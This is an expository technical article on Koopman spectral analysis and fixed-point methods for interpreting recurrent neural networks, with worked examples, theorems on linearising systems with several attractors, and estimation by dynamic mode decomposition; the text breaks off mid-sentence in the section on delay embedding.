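# Koopman spectral analysis of recurrent networks, and its limits when inputs drive the network

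## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, with and without input

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used these networks for text, speech and control, and neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are right, but it doesn't show how the trained network produces them. Some researchers try to work this out using dynamical systems theory, which studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule. One of their methods, Koopman spectral analysis, describes the changing hidden state through the eigenvalues of a linear operator that acts on functions of the state. The classical theory covers systems that run without input, whereas a recurrent network normally receives new input at every step.

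### The update rule

Write h(t) for the hidden state at step t and u(t) for the input, which may be a word in the form of a vector or a reading from a sensor. One step of the network is then

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),

where F stays the same once training is over. In the simplest common design, the tanh network, the rule is

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U u(t)).

The matrix W holds the weights from the hidden state to itself, U holds the weights from the input, and tanh maps each entry of the result to a value between −1 and 1. A readout, usually a linear map y = V h + b, turns the hidden state into an output. A network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative needs its readout only once, after the last word.

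Many networks have gated units in place of plain tanh units, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the unit computes from the current input and the previous state. As Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, explain, a plain unit overwrites its content at every step, while the gates of an LSTM or GRU control how much old content the unit keeps and how much new content it adds. In a GRU the new value is (1 − z) times the old value plus z times a candidate value, where z is one of the gates. Since z depends on the input, so does the rate at which a GRU forgets. (An LSTM carries a separate memory cell alongside its output, and for an LSTM h stands for the two together.)

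### Autonomous and input-driven systems

A dynamical system is autonomous when its next state depends only on its current state, and input-driven when its next state also depends on an input that the system's own state does not determine. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) count most systems of interest in neuroscience and machine learning as input-driven. The exceptions they give are working-memory circuits and central pattern generators (the circuits behind rhythmic movements such as walking), which can be treated as roughly autonomous.

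Holding the input at a constant value c makes any recurrent network autonomous, because the next state, h(t+1) = F(h(t), c), then depends only on the current state. Changing the constant changes the system, sometimes drastically. One example is the single-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u). With u = 0, the state settles near +0.96 if it starts positive and near −0.96 if it starts negative, so the unit stores one bit. With u = 1, the state settles near 0.995 from every starting value, so the unit no longer stores the bit.

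Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, treat a network whose inputs come from a finite set as switching among autonomous systems, one for each input value. A text network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would then switch among 10,000 such systems, with the text determining which one applies at each step.

Knowing how the network behaves under every constant input is not enough to predict how it behaves when the input switches. If the single unit starts at −0.96 and receives u = 1 for one or two steps, it falls back to −0.96 once the input returns to zero. After three steps of input, the state has crossed zero, and it settles at +0.96 instead. The response therefore depends on how long an input lasts as well as which input it is. Ashwin and Ceni found more generally that the minimum and maximum number of times each input occurs in a row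 are crucial to how many distinct stable responses a network has to a given input sequence. They also construct two one-dimensional maps, each with a single attracting point, and show that alternating between them produces infinitely many attracting points.

### Eigenvalues and the memory horizon

Linear systems are the ones that mathematics handles completely. In the autonomous case the rule is h(t+1) = A h(t) for some matrix A. An eigenvector v of A is a direction that A only rescales, so that A v = λ v, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A state that starts along v is λᵗ v after t steps. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, every starting state is a weighted sum of them, and each term goes its own way:

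h(t) = c₁ λ₁ᵗ v₁ + … + cₙ λₙᵗ vₙ.

A term shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue flips the term's sign at every step. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs and describe rotation, and each step turns the component by the angle of λ in the complex plane. If a pair has modulus 0.9 and angle 30 degrees, its component completes a turn every 12 steps and shrinks over that turn to 0.9¹², or about 28%, of its original size.

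Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, convert an eigenvalue into a number of steps that they call the memory horizon. Choose a small fraction ε below which a component no longer counts. The component reaches that fraction when |λ|^τ = ε, which gives

τ = ln(ε) / ln|λ|.

For ε = 0.01 and |λ| = 0.99, the horizon ln ε / ln|λ| is −4.605 / −0.01005, or about 458 steps. It is about 4,600 steps for |λ| = 0.999 and only 44 for |λ| = 0.9. A small error in an eigenvalue estimated from data can therefore change the estimated memory tenfold. At |λ| = 1 the horizon is infinite, and above 1 the component grows. Some researchers prefer the time constant 1/|ln|λ||, which is the same formula with ε set to 1/e, about 37%.

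This picture mostly holds for a linear system with inputs, because the inputs change the state but not the eigenvalues. If h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), each input adds a vector B u(t), which then decays or rotates according to the eigenvalues of A. In a tanh network, the input is inside the nonlinearity, so it also affects the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. The Jacobian is D W, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − hᵢ(t+1)², which depend on u(t). For the single unit above, the derivative at the resting state is 0.17 when u = 0 and 0.02 when u = 1.

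### Fixed-point analysis

Near a state that hardly moves, a smooth nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, built on this fact the method that later studies of trained networks have relied on most. First one fixes the input at some constant c. Then one searches by computer for states at which

q(h) = ½ |F(h, c) − h|²

is zero or very small. This quantity is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. (Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, where q is half the squared speed.) Where q is zero the state is a fixed point. Where q is merely tiny it is a slow point, which may be as good as fixed for the length of a task. The search begins from many states that the network visited while doing its task, so that the results bear on its actual operation. Finally one computes the Jacobian at each point found and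 reads off its eigenvalues. The search also turns up saddles, points that attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few, which one would not find by simply running the network until it settles.

Sussillo and Barak's first large example was a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, which makes eight possible memories. With the input at zero, 600 starting states led to 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and saddles with a single unstable direction lay between them. As Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and then went over to the other memory. Because they varied the pulse size directly and observed the result, this is good evidence that the saddle governs the switch.

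Holding the input at zero was sensible for the first network because its input pulses were brief. It would have been wrong for the second, which received a steady input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. Each input value had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the dynamics linearised around that point rotated at very nearly the target frequency. None of these fixed points existed without the input. As Sussillo and Barak put it, "the input conditionally defines a new dynamical system for each oscillation frequency". They left the analysis of networks while an input is changing as a possible extension.

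When a network's input changes at every step, the usual workaround is to find the fixed points under a constant input, linearise around them, and then examine how the real inputs deflect the state from the path it would otherwise take. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) describe this procedure in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*.

### The line attractor in sentiment networks

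The best-known result of this procedure comes from *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained tanh networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated design to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three sets of reviews. They then held the input at zero and found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the points lay along a one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout weights.

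Such a curve is called a line attractor. The state quickly moves onto it and then stays roughly where it landed, so its position along the curve can store a quantity, in this case a running balance of favourable and unfavourable words. A word like "delicious" pushes the state one way along the curve, "mediocre" pushes it the other way, and neutral words barely move it.

The eigenvalues show how long a push lasts. In the linearised network, a word u that occurs k steps before the end of the review changes the final state by

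Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J u),

where J is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, and rₐ and ℓₐ are the right and left eigenvectors that belong to λₐ. The product ℓₐ · J u is the amount of the word that enters component a, λₐᵏ is the share that survives to the end, and rₐ is the direction in which it shifts the state. The slowest component had a time constant of about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999. The next two lasted about 100 words and the rest faded sooner. The average Yelp review runs to about 175 words, so only a handful of components could carry anything from its opening to its end.

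Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement across designs and datasets, though the tanh network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. They acknowledged that a balance of words ignores word order. On Yelp, the gated networks scored about two percentage points higher than a model that only weighs individual words. On the IMDB film reviews, that simple model slightly outdid every network, which suggests that weighing individual words can work well on its own. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied the effects of word order with an artificial task in which "extremely" affected only the next word and "not" affected the next four. The GRU they trained on it again had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1, as well as faster-decaying components that they linked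 to the two modifying words.

The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state fairly well, with an error of around 10%. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear model trained directly on the task came within about three percentage points of the LSTM. The task therefore hardly needs nonlinearity, and the drop in accuracy must come mainly from approximating this particular network piecewise.

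Other tasks give less tidy results. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained small networks to sort spoken-assistant requests into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The final hidden states formed seven distinct clusters, but at zero input the networks they tabulated had only three to five stable fixed points, along with some saddles. Unless the search missed some, at least two intents in each of these networks had no stable fixed point of their own, and the words of the request must have helped bring the state to its cluster.

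### The complaint that the analysis is local

A linearisation is reliable only near the point where it is taken. Under zero input, the single unit from earlier holds its bit indefinitely, stored as which of its two resting states it is near. The eigenvalue at each state is 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks below 1% within three steps. That number alone would suggest a very short memory, because the eigenvalue at either state carries no information about the other.

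Sussillo and Barak devised fixed-point analysis. Dabholkar and Barak (2025) later argued, in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, that fixed points do not capture how a system with several stable states is organised as a whole. In particular, local linearisation cannot predict whether a large perturbation will push the state across the boundary into another attractor's basin. They also give the example of an oscillator that settles at one of two amplitudes. It never comes to rest, so it has no fixed points to linearise around, but a boundary still separates its two behaviours.

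Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, raise the same objection about locality and warn that it may lead to inconsistent results. Like Dabholkar and Barak, they use the Koopman operator, which is linear over the whole state space and doesn't require a fixed point. This addresses the objection about locality, but inputs are a separate problem. Dabholkar and Barak define their method for autonomous systems, so anyone applying it to a recurrent network must again decide how to handle the input u(t).

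## The Koopman operator and its eigenfunctions

With the input fixed at a constant c, F(h, c) shortens to F(h). An observable is any function g that assigns a number to each state, such as the activity of one unit, the square of that activity, or the network's readout. The Koopman operator K turns an observable into its value one step later:

(Kg)(h) = g(F(h)).

For the single-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), K turns the observable h into tanh(2h) and the observable h² into tanh²(2h). K is linear whatever F is, since for any observables f and g and any numbers α and β

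K(αf + βg)(h) = αf(F(h)) + βg(F(h)) = α(Kf)(h) + β(Kg)(h).

The Koopman operator K is linear, but it acts on observables rather than on the state itself. The state of a 100-unit network is a list of 100 numbers, while the observables on it form an infinite-dimensional space, so K is in effect an infinite matrix.

Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, the frictionless systems of classical mechanics. A year later he and John von Neumann extended the theory to systems with a continuous spectrum. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the 1931 paper was central to the proofs of the ergodic theorem, which concerns long-run averages. In a frictionless system every eigenvalue has modulus 1, so no mode decays. Igor Mezić's 2005 mode decomposition also began with motion that had already settled on an attractor.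 He and others then extended the theory to systems that dissipate energy, whose eigenvalues can lie inside the unit circle, and this extension is needed to analyze networks that forget.

### Eigenfunctions in a worked example

An eigenfunction is an observable φ that the dynamics only multiply by a constant, its eigenvalue:

φ(F(h)) = λ φ(h).

After t steps its value is λᵗ φ(h), however nonlinear F may be. (The constant function 1 is always an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, and it carries no information.) Two units are enough for an example:

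h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t)
h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + h₁(t)².

The observable h₁ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and its square h₁² is one with eigenvalue 0.81. The observable h₂ isn't an eigenfunction, because h₁² feeds into it at every step. One can try to correct for this by subtracting some multiple b of h₁². A step later, h₂ − b h₁² has become

0.5 h₂ + (1 − 0.81 b) h₁².

This equals 0.5 (h₂ − b h₁²) only if 1 − 0.81 b = −0.5 b, which gives b = 1/0.31, or about 3.226. So h₂ − 3.226 h₁² is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5.

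Suppose the network starts at h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1. The table follows each eigenfunction three steps ahead.

| Eigenfunction | Value at the start | Factor over three steps | Value after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.729 |
| h₁² | 1 | 0.81³ = 0.5314 | 0.5314 |
| h₂ − 3.226 h₁² | −2.226 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | −0.2782 |

Adding 3.226 × 0.5314 back to the last value gives h₂ = 1.436. Direct iteration from (1, 1) gives (0.9, 1.5), (0.81, 1.56) and (0.729, 1.436), so the two methods agree.

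Linearising at the fixed point (0, 0) does much worse here. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 and no connection between the units, so it predicts h₂ = 0.125 after three steps, less than a tenth of the true value. It also underestimates the second unit's memory. With ε = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory horizon of about 7 steps, but h₂ also contains a trace of h₁², which is multiplied by 0.81 at each step and lasts about 22 steps.

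The third eigenfunction is zero on the parabola h₂ = 3.226 h₁². A state on this curve stays on it, and any other state's vertical distance from the curve halves at each step.

### The mode decomposition

Writing the state as a sum of eigenfunctions gives a formula for its whole future:

h(t) = λ₁ᵗ φ₁(h(0)) v₁ + λ₂ᵗ φ₂(h(0)) v₂ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the Koopman modes. In the example they are (1, 0) for the eigenvalue 0.9, (0, 3.226) for 0.81 and (0, 1) for 0.5. The eigenvalue λⱼ sets how fast a component decays or rotates, the eigenfunction φⱼ gives the amount of that component in a given starting state, and the mode vⱼ gives its pattern across the measured quantities.

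Modes depend on what one measures, unlike eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which are properties of the operator. If one records only h₁, the modes for the eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.5 are zero, so the recording contains no evidence of those eigenvalues. Doubling an eigenfunction halves its mode, so the length of a mode is arbitrary and only the product φⱼ(h(0)) vⱼ has a definite size.

For a linear system h(t+1) = A h(t), the modes are the right eigenvectors of A, and each left eigenvector ℓ gives an eigenfunction ℓ · h. The formula that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used to trace a word's effect through a sentiment network has this form. The Koopman version replaces the linear measurement ℓ · h with a function of h that can be nonlinear.

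### Products of eigenfunctions and redundant eigenvalues

If φ and ψ are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ and μ, then

φ(F(h)) ψ(F(h)) = λμ φ(h) ψ(h),

so their product is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λμ. The two-unit example therefore has an eigenvalue 0.9ᵃ × 0.5ᵇ for every pair of whole numbers a and b, including 0.729, 0.45 and 0.25. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) distinguishes the principal eigenfunctions, which generate the rest, from the monomial ones, which are products of their powers. At a stable fixed point the principal eigenfunctions have the eigenvalues of the Jacobian.

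A long list of eigenvalues can thus describe very few processes. For example, the earlier oscillation has modulus 0.9 and turns once every 12 steps. Squaring its eigenfunction gives a second component, which has modulus 0.81 and turns once every 6 steps. Multiplying the eigenfunction by its complex conjugate gives a third, which decays by a factor of 0.81 per step without turning. Someone reading the spectrum might count two oscillations and a decay, though the system has only one oscillation. Telling whether an eigenvalue of 0.81 comes from a second process or is the square of 0.9 requires comparing the eigenfunctions, because the eigenvalue is the same in both cases. A redundant eigenvalue can still be necessary for prediction, as 0.81 is for h₂.

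The spectrum also depends on which observables are allowed. The function √|h₁| is continuous, and its eigenvalue is √0.9, or about 0.949, with a memory horizon twice as long as that of h₁. The eigenvalues of the positive powers of |h₁| fill the whole interval between 0 and 1. Requiring eigenfunctions to be infinitely differentiable leaves only products of whole-number powers of 0.9 and 0.5. A claim that a network has a certain Koopman eigenvalue is therefore incomplete unless the allowed observables are specified.

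### The continuous spectrum

The spectrum of a matrix consists only of eigenvalues, but an operator on an infinite-dimensional space can also have a continuous spectrum. A number λ in the continuous spectrum has no eigenfunction, although some observables come arbitrarily close to satisfying the eigenvalue equation for λ.

For example, let each state be a point in the plane at radius r and angle θ, and let every step add r to the angle, so that points farther out rotate faster. After one step, the observable e^{iθ} becomes e^{ir} e^{iθ}. It is not an eigenfunction, because the factor e^{ir} varies with r. Setting e^{iθ} to zero outside a thin ring makes it nearly an eigenfunction, because r hardly varies within the ring. It would be an exact eigenfunction only if the ring had no width, but then the ring would have no area. Every rotation rate in the range of r belongs to the continuous spectrum.

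Chaotic systems have a continuous spectrum for a different reason. A standard example, the cat map, sends a point (x, y) of the unit square to (2x + y, x + y) and keeps only the fractional parts. Applying K repeatedly turns the wave e^{2πix} into finer and finer waves, with frequencies (2, 1), (5, 3), (13, 8) and so on. K never turns a square-integrable observable into a multiple of itself, however many times it is applied, unless the observable is constant. There is therefore no component whose decay or rotation one could follow.

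*Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) associates the continuous spectrum with chaotic behaviour, but a system with a continuous spectrum need not be chaotic. The motion of the rotating points above is perfectly regular. So is that of the undamped Duffing oscillator, a particle sliding without friction in a double well, which Brunton and colleagues use to make the same point. Its spectrum is continuous because its frequency varies continuously with its energy. Damping removes this continuous range of frequencies.

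If the operator has a continuous spectrum, the sum over modes is incomplete, and Mezić and colleagues add an integral to it. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) uses the sum alone only for systems whose spectrum consists entirely of eigenvalues. A matrix estimated from data always has finitely many eigenvalues, so we can't tell from its eigenvalues alone whether the integral is missing.

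### Invariant subspaces

The two-unit example was easy because three observables were enough. K maps h₁ to 0.9 h₁, h₁² to 0.81 h₁², and h₂ to 0.5 h₂ + h₁², so it maps any linear combination of the three to another. They therefore span an invariant subspace, on which a 3 × 3 matrix represents K exactly.

A finite list of observables rarely closes like this. If one adds a small term 0.1 h₂² to the second equation, h₂² has to join the list. Applying K to h₂² then produces h₂⁴, applying it again produces h₂⁸, and the list never closes. In the tanh network, each application of K adds another nested tanh. One can always build a finite invariant subspace from a few eigenfunctions, but it may leave out the quantities one wants to predict. *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) recounts that control theorists were studying exact linear embeddings of nonlinear systems by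 the 1980s. Most practical work now uses subspaces that are only approximately invariant.

Mezić and colleagues measure how far a subspace falls short by the worst relative error over one step, across all observables in it. Their example resembles the one above:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.4 (sin x₂(t) + x₁(t)²) + 0.01 x₂(t)².

The observables 1, x₁ and x₁² span an invariant subspace, so the error is zero, but they give no information about x₂. Adding x₂ raises the worst error to 4.8%. Adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3%, even though x₂² appears in the equations. A larger dictionary can therefore make the worst error much larger, because the subspace must also represent the future values of each new observable.

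### Networks with several memories

A limit set is the set of states a trajectory keeps approaching in the long run, such as a fixed point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. A network that stores memories as separate attractors has at least one limit set per memory. The single unit is about the smallest example, with resting states near ±0.96 and an unstable fixed point at 0.

At any fixed point h*, φ(h*) = φ(F(h*)) = λφ(h*), so φ(h*) must be zero unless λ is 1. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (Netto, Kale and colleagues, 2026) proves the continuous-time version of this and uses it to improve eigenfunctions estimated from data. Every decaying or oscillating eigenfunction is therefore zero at both memories of the single unit, so its value can't be used to distinguish them.

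That leaves the eigenvalue 1. An eigenfunction with this eigenvalue is constant along each trajectory. If it is also continuous, it must have the same value at every positive starting state as at +0.96, and the same value at every negative one as at −0.96. Continuity at 0 then makes these two values equal. So no continuous eigenfunction distinguishes a stored 1 from a stored 0.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, proved a general theorem of this kind for systems in continuous time. It has three main conditions:

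- The region of states is path-connected, which means that an unbroken path inside it joins any two states.
- Every trajectory is precompact: it stays bounded and doesn't approach a point missing from the region.
- The limit sets are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Let G be any continuous map of the states that turns the system's trajectories into trajectories of a finite-dimensional linear system. The theorem states that G sends all the limit sets to the same set. If there are two or more limit sets, G can't be one-to-one, so the original state can't be recovered from the linear one.

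The proof relies on the shape of basins. In a linear system, bounded trajectories that start close together stay close together, up to a fixed factor. A state on the edge of a basin therefore ends up where nearby states in the basin do, so the basin includes its edge. If G kept the limit sets apart, the connected image of the region would split into countably many separate closed pieces, which a 1918 theorem by Wacław Sierpiński rules out.

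In the simplest case, every trajectory of a recurrent network, which updates its state h to F(h) in discrete steps, settles at one of finitely many fixed points. Suppose that a list G of continuous observables satisfies G(F(h)) = A G(h) for some matrix A. Then, as n grows, Aⁿ G(h) converges to the value of G at the fixed point that h eventually reaches. This limit is linear in the vector G(h) and therefore continuous in h, but it can take only finitely many values. A continuous function with finitely many values on a connected region is constant, so G is the same at every fixed point.

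Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network has eight stable memories. If its limit sets are countable, any finite set of continuous observables that evolves exactly linearly has the same values at all eight. Those values therefore can't be used to tell which three bits the network is holding, and the set can't include the activities of all the units, because those differ from one memory to another.

The theorem does not apply to a perfect line attractor, which has uncountably many fixed points along a line. A linear system with eigenvalue 1 also has a line of fixed points. The sentiment networks come close to this case because they have a long row of slow points and an eigenvalue of about 0.999. Finite Koopman models should therefore suit a network that keeps a running balance better than one that switches between discrete memories.

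### The disputed claim about isolated fixed points

Researchers had often made the simpler claim that no system with several isolated fixed points has an exact, continuous and one-to-one linear description, but Brunton and colleagues' argument for it has a gap. They argued that a linear system has either one fixed point or a whole subspace of them, never exactly three. However, the original states may occupy only a curved surface within the linear system, and that surface can meet the subspace at isolated points.

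*Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) gives the simple example of a sphere turning steadily about its axis. The rotation is linear in three dimensions and fixes the whole axis, but the sphere meets the axis only at its two poles. Liu and colleagues' theorem allows this because each of the uncountably many circles of latitude is a separate limit set. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, also by Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), constructs systems in the plane and in higher dimensions that have several isolated fixed points and an exact linear description. The theorem does not apply to these systems because some trajectories run off to infinity.

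Neither exception helps a network with separate stable memories. Kvalheim and Arathoon also proved that a continuous-time system on a connected space has no continuous one-to-one linearisation if it has a compact attractor whose basin is not the whole space. Any system with two stable memories has such an attractor, since neither memory's basin can cover the whole space. This result doesn't require the limit sets to be countable.

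Discontinuous eigenfunctions can identify the stored bit exactly. For the single unit, the function that equals +1 for positive states and −1 for negative ones jumps at 0 and is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, because tanh(2h) always has the same sign as h. More generally, the function that equals 1 inside a given basin and 0 outside is also an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Many researchers use spaces of square-integrable functions for Koopman theory, and these spaces include these discontinuous functions.

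Dabholkar and Barak take another way out, with eigenfunctions that grow along trajectories. In continuous time an eigenfunction changes as e^{λt}, so growth means a positive λ. For the system dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable states at ±1 and a boundary at 0, they derive

ψ(x) = x / √|1 − x²|, with λ = 1.

ψ is zero exactly at the boundary, changes sign there, and becomes infinite at the two stable states. Liu and colleagues use a different eigenfunction for the same system, x⁻² − 1, with λ = −2. It is zero at the stable states and infinite at the boundary, and it equals ψ⁻² apart from its sign. Both functions are informative, but neither is continuous over the whole line.

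Multiplying ψ by a function that is constant on each basin doesn't change its eigenvalue, but it can make ψ vanish on an entire basin. When Dabholkar and Barak trained neural networks to find ψ, separate runs converged on different spurious solutions of this sort, so they added a penalty to the training to prevent these.

### In what sense the method is global

Mezić and colleagues say the operator provides "a global linear representation" of complex systems. This is true of the operator itself, since (Kg)(h) = g(F(h)) holds at every state. But one cannot compute with an exact infinite-dimensional description, and the claim is weaker for the finite models people use in practice.

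Kvalheim and Arathoon proved that a continuous-time flow on the basin of an asymptotically stable fixed point always has a continuous one-to-one linearisation, though the linearisation may need more coordinates than the original system. Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2021) rely on an earlier result of this type in *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, where they treat a neural network's weights during training as the state of a dynamical system. They expect the Koopman mode decomposition to be accurate as long as the weights are in the basin of some fixed point.

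Netto and colleagues show how to extend an eigenfunction from a small region around the fixed point to the rest of the basin. In discrete time their formula becomes

φ(h) = φ(Fⁿ(h)) / λⁿ.

To compute φ at a state outside the region where it is known, one runs the system forward from that state until it enters the region, then divides the value of φ there by λ once for each step taken. In a model of a generator connected to a power grid, functions estimated from data near the resting state directly certified up to 66% of the basin, and extending them this way recovered all of it, to within the spacing of the computational grid. The method requires a model that can be run from any state, and a trained network meets this requirement.

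The same formula shows why an eigenfunction cannot be extended past the edge of the basin. For the single unit, λ is about 0.17 at +0.96, and the eigenfunction with slope 1 there has a value of about −2 at h = 0.5. A state that starts at 0.001 needs about a dozen steps to get near +0.96, and the formula divides by λ for each step, so the eigenfunction's value at 0.001 is about −26 million. At 0, the edge of the basin, it becomes infinite. Within the basin, the eigenfunction describes the approach to one memory even far from the fixed point, where the Jacobian's linear approximation fails, but it gives no information about the other memory.

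An eigenfunction that extends over several basins may not distinguish between them. Brunton and colleagues give the example of the undamped Duffing oscillator's energy, which is constant along every trajectory and is therefore an eigenfunction on the whole state space. The energy is the same at the bottom of both wells, so its value doesn't determine which well the particle is in.

An approximate model can use functions that an exact one cannot. For the single unit, the observable tanh(50h) is continuous and very nearly +1 at one memory and −1 at the other. Applying K changes it by less than 0.0001 wherever |h| is above 0.1, so there it behaves almost exactly like an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, but close to 0 the change reaches 0.3. Liu and colleagues proved that no continuous embedding that separates two limit sets fits without error when the samples are dense and the interval between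 them is short enough. Recordings that seldom pass near the boundary between the memories may never reveal this error, though, and a small push there decides which memory the network keeps.

Koopman theory only partly answers the complaint that fixed-point analysis is local. The single unit's indefinite memory, which the Jacobian's eigenvalue of 0.17 does not capture, corresponds to a Koopman eigenvalue of 1 whose eigenfunction jumps at the boundary. But an analyst will find this eigenfunction only if the chosen observables are steep enough to approximate the jump.

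## Estimating the spectrum from recorded hidden states

The two-unit network's eigenfunctions could be worked out by hand. For a trained network, researchers instead record hidden states and fit a matrix that maps each state to the next. They use the eigenvalues of this matrix to estimate the Koopman eigenvalues. The estimates can be wrong even when the input is constant, which makes the network autonomous. Changing inputs add another bias.

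### Dynamic mode decomposition

Peter Schmid devised dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to extract patterns from fluid flows. The columns of one matrix are recorded states, and the columns of a second are the states one step later:

X = [h(1) h(2) … h(m)], Y = [h(2) h(3) … h(m+1)].

DMD finds the matrix A that minimises the sum of |h(t+1) − A h(t)|² over all pairs. The solution is A = Y X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for any matrix.

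In a large network the state hardly varies in many directions, so most analysts first reduce the dimension with a singular value decomposition, X = U Σ Vᵀ. The columns of U are patterns of activity across the units, in order of how much of the recorded activity they account for. Keeping the first r of them replaces the state h with r coordinates, U_rᵀ h, and the fitted matrix becomes

Ã = U_rᵀ Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹.

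Each eigenvalue λ of Ã has a right eigenvector w and a left eigenvector ℓ. The vector U_r w estimates the Koopman mode, and the function φ(h) = ℓ · U_rᵀ h estimates the eigenfunction.

The pairs can come from many sequences, because each column of Y only has to come one step after the matching column of X (Dawson, Hemati and colleagues, 2015, *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise*). Naiman and Azencot recorded the hidden states of a 256-unit GRU on 64 film reviews, each padded to 1,000 steps. They fitted a single matrix to the resulting 63,936 pairs.

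DMD gives the right eigenvalues if the eigenfunctions are linear in h. It has no constant term, which matters when a network settles away from zero. Once the single-unit network has settled, its state stays near +0.96, so DMD gives an eigenvalue of about 1, even though small disturbances shrink to 0.17 of their size at each step. Adding the constant function to the fit gives both eigenvalues, 1 and 0.17. Without the constant, an eigenvalue near 1 may mean only that the average state isn't zero.

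The two-unit network from earlier, with h₁(t+1) = 0.9 h₁(t) and h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + h₁(t)², shows how much depends on the recordings. Its eigenvalues include 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5. Plain DMD returns only two, and the second varies with the starting states. (Each recording here continues until the activity has died away.)

| Starting states | Eigenvalues from DMD |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.9 and 0.63 |
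| (1, 3.226) | 0.9 and 0.81 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1), pooled | 0.9 and 0.94 |

The value 0.63 isn't a product of powers of 0.9 and 0.5, so it corresponds to no smooth eigenfunction of the network. Pooling two mirror-image recordings is worse. It gives an eigenvalue of 0.94, which implies a memory horizon of about 78 steps (with ε = 0.01), whereas the network's slowest component actually lasts 44. The data contain no noise. The error arises because h₁² affects h₂, and no linear function of the state can represent h₁².

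### Extended DMD

Extended DMD fits the same kind of matrix to a dictionary, a list of observables ψ₁, …, ψ_N that the analyst chooses. Write ψ(h) for the column of their values at h, Ψ_X for the matrix of these columns at the recorded states, and Ψ_Y for the same one step later. The estimate is

K̂ = Ψ_Y Ψ_X⁺.

A left eigenvector ℓ of K̂ gives the estimated eigenfunction φ(h) = ℓ · ψ(h), which can now be nonlinear in h. Computing the modes also requires a map from the dictionary back to the state. *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks* (Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues, 2024) gets this map from a second least-squares fit, which finds the matrix C that brings Cψ(h) closest to h. If w is the right eigenvector for the same eigenvalue, scaled so that ℓ · w = 1, the mode is Cw.

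With the dictionary h₁, h₂, h₁², three pairs from the recording that starts at (1, 1) are enough to recover the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5 exactly. The eigenvalue 0.5 still can't be recovered from the recording that starts at (1, 3.226), because h₂ is always 3.226 times h₁² in that recording, which makes the third eigenfunction zero throughout.

Extended DMD is exact when the dictionary spans an invariant subspace. Otherwise, as the recordings grow, K̂ approaches a projection that applies the Koopman operator and then replaces the result with the nearest function the dictionary can form. Distance is averaged over the recorded states, so the choice of starting states matters. More recordings reduce the sampling error but not the projection error. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, note that the sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m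 for m independent random samples.

### Delay embedding

Another way to enlarge the dictionary is to use several consecutive measurements. For a measured quantity g, each column becomes a window of d values,

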